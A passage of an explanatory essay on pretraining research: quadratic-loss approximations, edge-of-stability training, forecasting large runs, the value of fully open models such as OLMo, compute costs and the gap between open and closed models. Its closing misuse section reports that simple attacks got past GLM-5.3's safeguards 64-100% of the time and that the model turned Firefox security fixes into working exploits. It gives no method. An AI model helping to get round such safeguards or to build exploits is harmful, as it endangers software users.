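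In *Anytime Pretraining*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) compared single long runs with separate cosine runs, each tuned for its own training length. The lengths went up to 32 times the Chinchilla amount of data for a 150M model and 16 times for a 300M one. The single runs used weight averaging, with a learning rate that either stayed constant or fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{t}$, and they closely tracked the best cosine result at every length. That comparison used the best settings in hindsight, so the researchers also chose settings by the results at 4 times the Chinchilla amount and followed those runs to the end. These runs still matched the cosine results, except at the shortest length.

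The work on momentum is so far theoretical. Momentum, which most optimizers use, moves the parameters along a running average of past gradients. In a bowl whose steepest direction is $\kappa$ times as steep as its shallowest, momentum with exact gradients cuts the number of steps from about $\kappa$ to about $\sqrt\kappa$, for example from 10,000 to 100. Morwani, Meterez and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Efficiency and Serial Runtime Tradeoffs for Stochastic Momentum Methods*, proved that with noisy batches the classic form of momentum saves no compute. It does extend the range of useful batch sizes, by up to a factor of $\sqrt\kappa$. A more elaborate form, accelerated SGD, can save compute, but mostly at small batches and only when the bowl's steepness falls off quickly from one direction to the next.

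The proofs cover linear regression with noiseless data, and the experiments use synthetic problems, not language models. According to the ICML abstract, the bounds suggest limits on "any first-order method", meaning any method that uses only gradients. This class is much broader than the two families the theorems cover.

### How long the approximation lasts

Seesaw and the averaging schedules could work for reasons unrelated to the bowl. Meterez, Nair and colleagues tested the approximation itself in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (July 2026). They trained a 150M-parameter model on 3 billion tokens of web text at batch sizes of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences, and saved a checkpoint after every tenth of the run. From each checkpoint, they trained for another tenth of the run on a simplified loss, with the same optimizer state and learning-rate schedule, and compared the result with the real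 run.

They simplified in two stages. A network's outputs $f(\theta)$ depend on its parameters in a complicated way, so the first approximation replaces them with a straight-line extrapolation from the checkpoint $\theta_0$:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(\theta) = f(\theta_0) + \nabla f(\theta_0)\,(\theta - \theta_0).$$

This linearized model keeps the ordinary loss function for next-token prediction. The second approximation also replaces that loss with a bowl,

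$$L_{\text{quad}}(\theta) = L(\theta_0) + \nabla L(\theta_0)^{\top}(\theta-\theta_0) + \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_0)^{\top} G\,(\theta-\theta_0),$$

where $G$ describes the curvature of the linearized model's loss. This is not the full second-order expansion of the real loss. Using $G$ leaves out a term that can make the surface bend downwards in some directions, so that the result is always a proper bowl.

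An approximation counted as accurate for as long as its predicted fall in loss since the checkpoint stayed within 10% of the actual fall. The table gives the length of that period as a percentage of the training budget. Each test ran for a tenth of the budget, so the highest possible value is 10.

| Batch size | Approximation | From 10% | From 40% | From 60% | From 80% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
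| 1 | linearized | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | quadratic | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| 64 | linearized | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 10.0 |
| 64 | quadratic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 1,024 | linearized | 0.3 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 7.4 | 10.0 |
| 1,024 | quadratic | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 6.5 | 10.0 |

At batch size 64, the linearized model stayed accurate for 0.3% of the training budget from the 40% checkpoint, or about 9 million tokens, and for 7.1% from the 80% checkpoint. The quadratic model did worse, at 0.0% and 5.2%. So for most of the run these approximations are accurate only briefly, but near the end they are surprisingly good.

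A likely reason is that the cosine schedule has by then made the steps small, so the parameters stay close to the checkpoint. The results for a constant learning rate with averaging are consistent with this, since the approximation tracked that run "very poorly". This is a problem for the wider programme, because *Anytime Pretraining* recommends that schedule as one of two, and the local approximation doesn't yet explain why it works.

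The same paper found a second mismatch, in the shape of the bowl. The proof behind the falling schedule in *Anytime Pretraining* assumes that, when the bowl's directions are ranked by steepness, the removable loss in the $i$-th direction falls as $i^{-b}$, with $b$ above 1. In the trained 150M model, the exponent was between 0.1 and 0.6, depending on how the researchers measured curvature. For an exponent that low, theory predicts that the noise part of the loss falls in proportion to $1/T$ with averaging, where $T$ is the length of training. Nearly all the tuned runs fitted a curve of that kind, so there is still a case for averaging even though the proof doesn't apply to this model.

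The direct test does not support the remark about "which run will win". Each simulation starts from a checkpoint of the real run and uses that network's own gradients and curvature, so someone must first train the model to that point. It forecasts only a short continuation of that run and does not rank competing runs. Seesaw comes closer, because its theory predicted beforehand which schedules would match, which would fail and how many steps the good ones would save, but those predictions are only about schedules. In a second talk the same week, *How far does Taylor's Theorem take us in deep learning?*, Kakade was more careful and claimed only that linearized models track the true loss "for a meaningful window".

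### Training at the edge of stability

In the one-parameter example, training diverges when the learning rate exceeds 2. For a quadratic loss whose largest curvature is $\lambda$, the limit is $2/\lambda$. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when networks are trained on all their data at every step, the curvature tends to rise until the learning rate is at this limit and then stay there, while the loss keeps falling. They called this the edge of stability. It is a problem for the quadratic model, which predicts that training diverges just past the limit, where real networks continue to train.

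Meterez and colleagues concluded that most language-model training happens within a factor of two of an edge of instability, whatever the batch size. Starting from their checkpoints, they trained on the quadratic model with the learning rate and batch size each multiplied by factors from a quarter to four. They ran each combination ten times and recorded which runs diverged. The learning rate alone decided the outcome at batch size 1,024, but at batch sizes 1 and 64 the ratio of learning rate to batch size did, which means that noise caused the instability. They first had to remove the most extreme 1% of sequences, because otherwise nearly every setting diverged after a single spike.

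*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that training at the edge is "prevalent but not universal". The study examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs. The October 2026 version reports models of 43M to 787M parameters, while the earlier conference abstract gives sizes up to 1.7B. In their tests, edge-of-stability behavior disappeared when the batch was small enough or the learning rate had fallen far enough. They also found that the full second-order expansion eventually fails at every learning rate, because the loss curves downwards in a few directions and the approximation diverges along them. The Kempner team's choice of $G$ avoids this problem by construction, so its "defense" applies to a more stable approximation than the one Cai and colleagues criticize.

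The Kempner reply raises two objections about small batches. Cai and colleagues varied only the learning rate, so they could not separate instability caused by noise from ordinary instability. They also ran their simulations for at most 50 steps, which with small batches cover very little text, perhaps too little for an instability to show. The October version of Cai and colleagues' paper does not respond to the reply. Its definition of the stability limit includes the noise between batches, which partly meets the first objection, but the simulations still run for a fixed number of steps. The Kempner team has the better argument on small batches, though it tested only one model size and Cai and colleagues did many more runs. Both groups agree that training leaves the edge of stability as the learning rate decays, which is also when the quadratic model predicts best.

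### Forecasting large runs from small ones

The strongest evidence that a quadratic model can forecast whole runs comes from outside Harvard. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, treat a language model as a bowl with infinitely many directions, each shallower than the last. A model with $N$ parameters can learn only the first $N$. After $K$ steps with batch size $B$, its predicted loss is

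$$L = E + \sum_{n>N}\frac{P}{n^{p}} + \sum_{n\le N}\frac{P}{n^{p}}\Big(1-\frac{\gamma Q}{n^{q}}\Big)^{2K} + \frac{V(N,K)}{B}.$$

$E$ means the same as in a scaling law. The first sum is the loss in directions the model cannot reach. The second is the loss from what it has not yet learned, which shrinks at every step as the error in $\theta$ did. The last term is the noise. The remaining letters are constants, most fitted to small runs, and a further correction accounts for the effect of normalization layers at small batch sizes. An ordinary scaling law has no term for batch size.

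Li and Maddison fitted the formula to small runs and tested it on runs with up to about 1,000 times as much compute, on models of up to 2B parameters. Its error on the larger runs was $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ on their scale, compared with $9.0 \times 10^{-5}$ for a standard scaling law. The scaling law had fitted the small runs better, so the quadratic formula's advantage is in extrapolation, and it appeared only beyond about 20 times the compute. Up to that point, the two did equally well. On a second set of models, with only a sixfold gap in compute, the quadratic formula was slightly more accurate.

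The formula comes much closer than restarting from a checkpoint to predicting which run will win, and by how much. But it is weaker on the learning rate, where the Kempner work is strongest. Changing the initial learning rate changes the formula's predicted losses more than the real ones, so Li and Maddison leave open whether it can be used to choose a learning rate or predict how that choice interacts with batch size. Cengiz Pehlevan's group at the Kempner takes a different approach to the learning rate, working out how to transfer the best settings from a small model to a wider or deeper one.

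## Does the science of language models need fully open models?

In the Kempner studies, researchers changed a model's training data and observed the effect, which nobody can do with a model whose training data are secret. When they released OLMo in 2024, Groeneveld and colleagues argued that researchers need full access to language models to study their strengths, biases and risks. Their main complaint was that even developers who published a model's weights often withheld its pretraining data or described them in too little detail for anyone to reproduce them, which made it hard to study how data affect what a model can do. In GeekWire's *Allen Institute for AI promises new insights into large language models*, Hannaneh Hajishirzi, who led the project, compared working without the training data to "studying the solar system without a telescope."

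*Echo Chamber*, by Zhao, Kakade and colleagues, makes a narrower argument, using Qwen as its example. Many studies of reinforcement learning rely on this family of open-weight models, but its developers have not disclosed the synthetic mathematics and code in its pretraining data. When reinforcement learning improves a Qwen model, an outsider can't tell whether it added a skill or brought out one that the model had already learned from the undisclosed data.

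### Inspecting, tracing and rerunning

These arguments cover three activities that need different amounts of openness.

| What a researcher wants to do | What it takes | Release that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect a finished model | the weights | open-weight |
| Trace a model's behaviour to its data | the weights and the training data | fully open |
| Rerun pretraining with one thing changed | the data, code and settings; checkpoints save compute | fully open, or open data and code without any weights |

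A closed model allows none of them. Styler, a linguist at UC San Diego, points out that users can't even confirm that a company's interface is running the same model as it was yesterday, so they can't run a controlled experiment.

Open weights solve that problem and let researchers look inside the network. Ai2's *Clinical NLP using Olmo* (2025) describes a team at Northeastern University that looked for where a model encodes a patient's gender or race. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) includes this work among several studies for which a fully open model was "essential". That seems too strong here, because finding where a network represents an attribute takes only the weights, though explaining how the representation arose may well take the training data.

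By contrast, outsiders cannot trace a model's behavior to its training data if the company keeps that data secret. Researchers at Johns Hopkins asked why models treat some topics as current while relying on stale information. According to Ai2's article on this work, they could check which versions of a document had entered Olmo's training set and survived the removal of duplicates. Researchers at Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can make a model's progress look larger than it is. Groeneveld and colleagues removed from OLMo's training data any document that shared paragraphs with Paloma, their test of how well models predict text from many sources. They warned that models trained without this precaution may look better than they are.

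As an example of rerunning training, Ai2 (2025) cites Hoyeon Chang, Minjoon Seo and colleagues, who restarted training from OLMo's public checkpoints with specially written passages added to the training text. This let them watch the model learn particular facts and later forget them.

James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, says in the institute's *Open Weight Models Aren't Enough* that a model released only as weights is "open distribution," not an open model. OpenAI's 2025 open-weight release fits this description. According to GeekWire, the company described the training data only as having a "focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge."

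Still, a lot of good science needs only the weights. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning and found that it narrowed their range. Pretraining was the same on both sides of the comparison, so its secrecy doesn't undermine this finding, but without the pretraining data no one can find out which of it caused the effect. The claim that language models can't be studied scientifically without their data is therefore too broad, though it is right for questions about what pretraining causes.

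### What the Kempner uses and what it publishes

The Kempner studies mostly belong in the last row of the table, because the researchers trained their own small models and did not need OLMo's weights. Nearly all of this work could have gone ahead if Ai2 had published its code and data but not the finished OLMo. The released checkpoints mattered more to Ai2's own researchers, who started their batch-size runs from them.

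Even "fully open" data can come from models that aren't fully open. GPT-3.5, a closed model, wrote the 12.3 million solutions in TinyGSM. Mixtral wrote the solutions in OpenMathInstruct1, and Llama 3.1 wrote those in OpenMathInstruct2. Both are open-weight models with undisclosed training data. Zhao and colleagues could read every solution their models learned from, which is enough for their question. But they could not have made these datasets using only fully open tools, at least not at the same quality.

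In *Open Science Resources*, the Kempner Institute commits to making its research publicly accessible and points to its pages on GitHub and Hugging Face, the main sites for sharing code and models. The individual studies have a good record of openness. The loss-to-loss study came with its analysis notebooks, training code and trained models. Zhao and colleagues published their code, and their datasets were already public.

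The institute also publishes general tools. The engineering team's catalogue, Kempner Institute's *Open Source Hub*, has twelve entries, many of which help people run jobs on a cluster or monitor its GPUs. The most relevant to pretraining is KempnerForge, a program for training models on anything from one GPU to many machines. According to Kempner Institute's *KempnerForge*, a researcher describes an experiment in a configuration file and can change the model's size, the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule or the mixture of datasets by editing one setting, without altering the rest of the experiment. The program can also record a network's internal activity at any layer and automatically resume jobs that a shared cluster interrupts.

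This makes it easier to rerun training with one thing changed. But KempnerForge is a tool for new runs, so it does not replace OLMo. With OLMo, Ai2 also published the complete history of large training runs, which a university could not afford to repeat just to examine them.

### What an outsider could repeat

The walkthrough in the Kempner Institute's *Quickstart* trains a 20M-parameter model on a single GPU in under a minute. The run uses synthetic data and only checks that the installation works. The same program includes configurations for models of up to 70B parameters, and the institute has measured the program's speed on up to 32 GPUs.

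The rule of thumb that a run takes $6ND$ operations gives an idea of what lies in between. An A100 that sustains 40% of its peak speed performs about $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, so one model from the quadratic-model study, with 150M parameters and 3 billion tokens, would take

$$\frac{6 \times (1.5\times10^{8}) \times (3\times10^{9})}{1.25\times10^{14}} \approx 21{,}600 \text{ seconds},$$

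or six hours. The other rows below come from the same calculation. Small models often run less efficiently than this, so the first figure may be optimistic.

| Pretraining run | Operations | A100 time |
|---|---|---|
| 150M parameters, 3 billion tokens | $2.7 \times 10^{18}$ | 6 hours |
| 1B parameters, 50 billion tokens (Bansal and colleagues) | $3 \times 10^{20}$ | 4 weeks |
| 3.3B parameters (loss-to-loss prediction) | about $10^{21}$ | 3 months |
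| OLMo 7B, 2.46 trillion tokens | about $10^{23}$ | 26 years |

A group with one eight-GPU server could repeat any single run in the first two rows within days. It could probably also redo the 150M-parameter parts of *Echo Chamber* and of the work on training schedules. Sweeps are harder because they require dozens or hundreds of runs. But an outsider can download the 528 trained models from the loss-to-loss study and measure their losses on new text without repeating the pretraining. Publishing the small models therefore makes the research easier to reproduce than publishing the code alone.

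### How far behind the open models are

Findings from small models may not hold for larger ones, and this doubt grows as open models fall further behind the systems people use.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These are minimum figures, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

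The gap varies with the skill and the kind of test. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry of the research group Epoch AI, found that the strongest open-weight model at hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average gap in general ability at four months for the early part of the year. An older analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones.

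These figures all describe open-weight models, and fully open ones are further behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training-data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. There are exceptions besides Ai2, such as a Swiss public consortium that released a national model's weights, data and code. But when Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo's post-training, left Ai2 in 2026, he wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that its models were "obviously" far from the frontier, even for their size. He also judged that fully open post-training recipes were about as far behind as they had ever been, and falling further.

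In 2024, OLMo 7B scored almost as well as Llama 2 at the same size, so a finding about one was likely to hold for the other. That is much less true now. The largest Olmo 3 has 32B parameters, while Ergo has about 1.1 trillion. Much of what distinguishes the newest models also comes from post-training for long agentic tasks, where Lambert thinks the open recipes are falling behind. Researchers need open data as much as they did in 2024, but the models that come with it are now less like the most important ones.

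How serious this is depends on the question. Marc Marone, one of the Johns Hopkins researchers, told Ai2 that a documented model "doesn't need to be the absolute best model" for others to form and test hypotheses with it. This is a good answer for questions about learning rates, batch sizes or data choice, since developers also settle these on small runs. Magnusson and colleagues describe testing data at a single small scale as common practice. Unlike outsiders, though, developers can then check the choice in the large run. For questions about what a frontier model learned from its own data, a result on Olmo is only a hypothesis until someone with access tests it. The companies have that access, but they share less of what they find. Stanford HAI's directors write in *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025) that Google DeepMind had introduced six-month embargoes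 and stricter internal review of papers.

### Who pays for it

Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, explains why the history of open-source software is a poor guide to open models. Programmers can donate their labour, but training a model also takes chips and electricity, which somebody has to buy. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, acknowledges that academics favour open models partly because their research depends on them. He adds that if open models learn from the outputs of closed ones, as some American companies allege, they are largely "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp." The machine-written solutions in *Echo Chamber* are a small, harmless example of this dependence on closed models.

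Groeneveld and colleagues offer a partial reply: people who build on a released model don't have to train their own, which saves money and energy. Lambert similarly describes Ai2's best work as research infrastructure, because a public recipe lets many researchers ask questions that Ai2 would never have time for. Both are good reasons to fund open models, but neither identifies who should pay. The compute for Olmo 3's 32B Think model cost $2.75 million, which is modest beside what companies spend but large for a university, and that figure excludes salaries and failed experiments. Stanford HAI's directors propose research centres that pool computing power, data and staff across universities. The cost matters much less for work like the Kempner's, which can continue on existing code and data even if no new large Olmo appears, though it would lose a recent large run to check its small ones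 against.

### Misuse

Groeneveld and colleagues accepted from the start, in their ethics statement for OLMo, that people may use open models to cause harm. They argued that openness also speeds up research on those harms, and that comparable models were already available under permissive licences, so a stricter licence for OLMo would not have removed the overall risk.

Events in 2026 have made the concession look more important. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's protected models. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, but outside evidence also shows that the model is dangerous. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the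 Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that no developer can enforce a safeguard on weights that people have already downloaded.

Fasano and colleagues grant that defenders can use GLM-5.3 too. The studies Ai2 cites also give the OLMo team's first reply some support, since they deal with real harms such as clinical bias, but they are not evidence that openness helps against deliberate attackers. The second reply works only for a model no more capable than those already available, so it would fail for a fully open model that led the field. It was reasonable for OLMo in 2024 and is stronger for Olmo today, because an attacker would choose GLM-5.3 instead.

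The misuse objection is therefore a weak argument against the kind of science the Kempner does. An attacker wants the weights of a capable model, but the Kempner researchers mainly needed data and code, and the models they trained are far too weak to help an attacker. The decision to release is harder for a fully open model near the frontier, which would be the most useful to study and the most dangerous to release. Ai2 has not had to make that decision because its models have never been close enough to the frontier.
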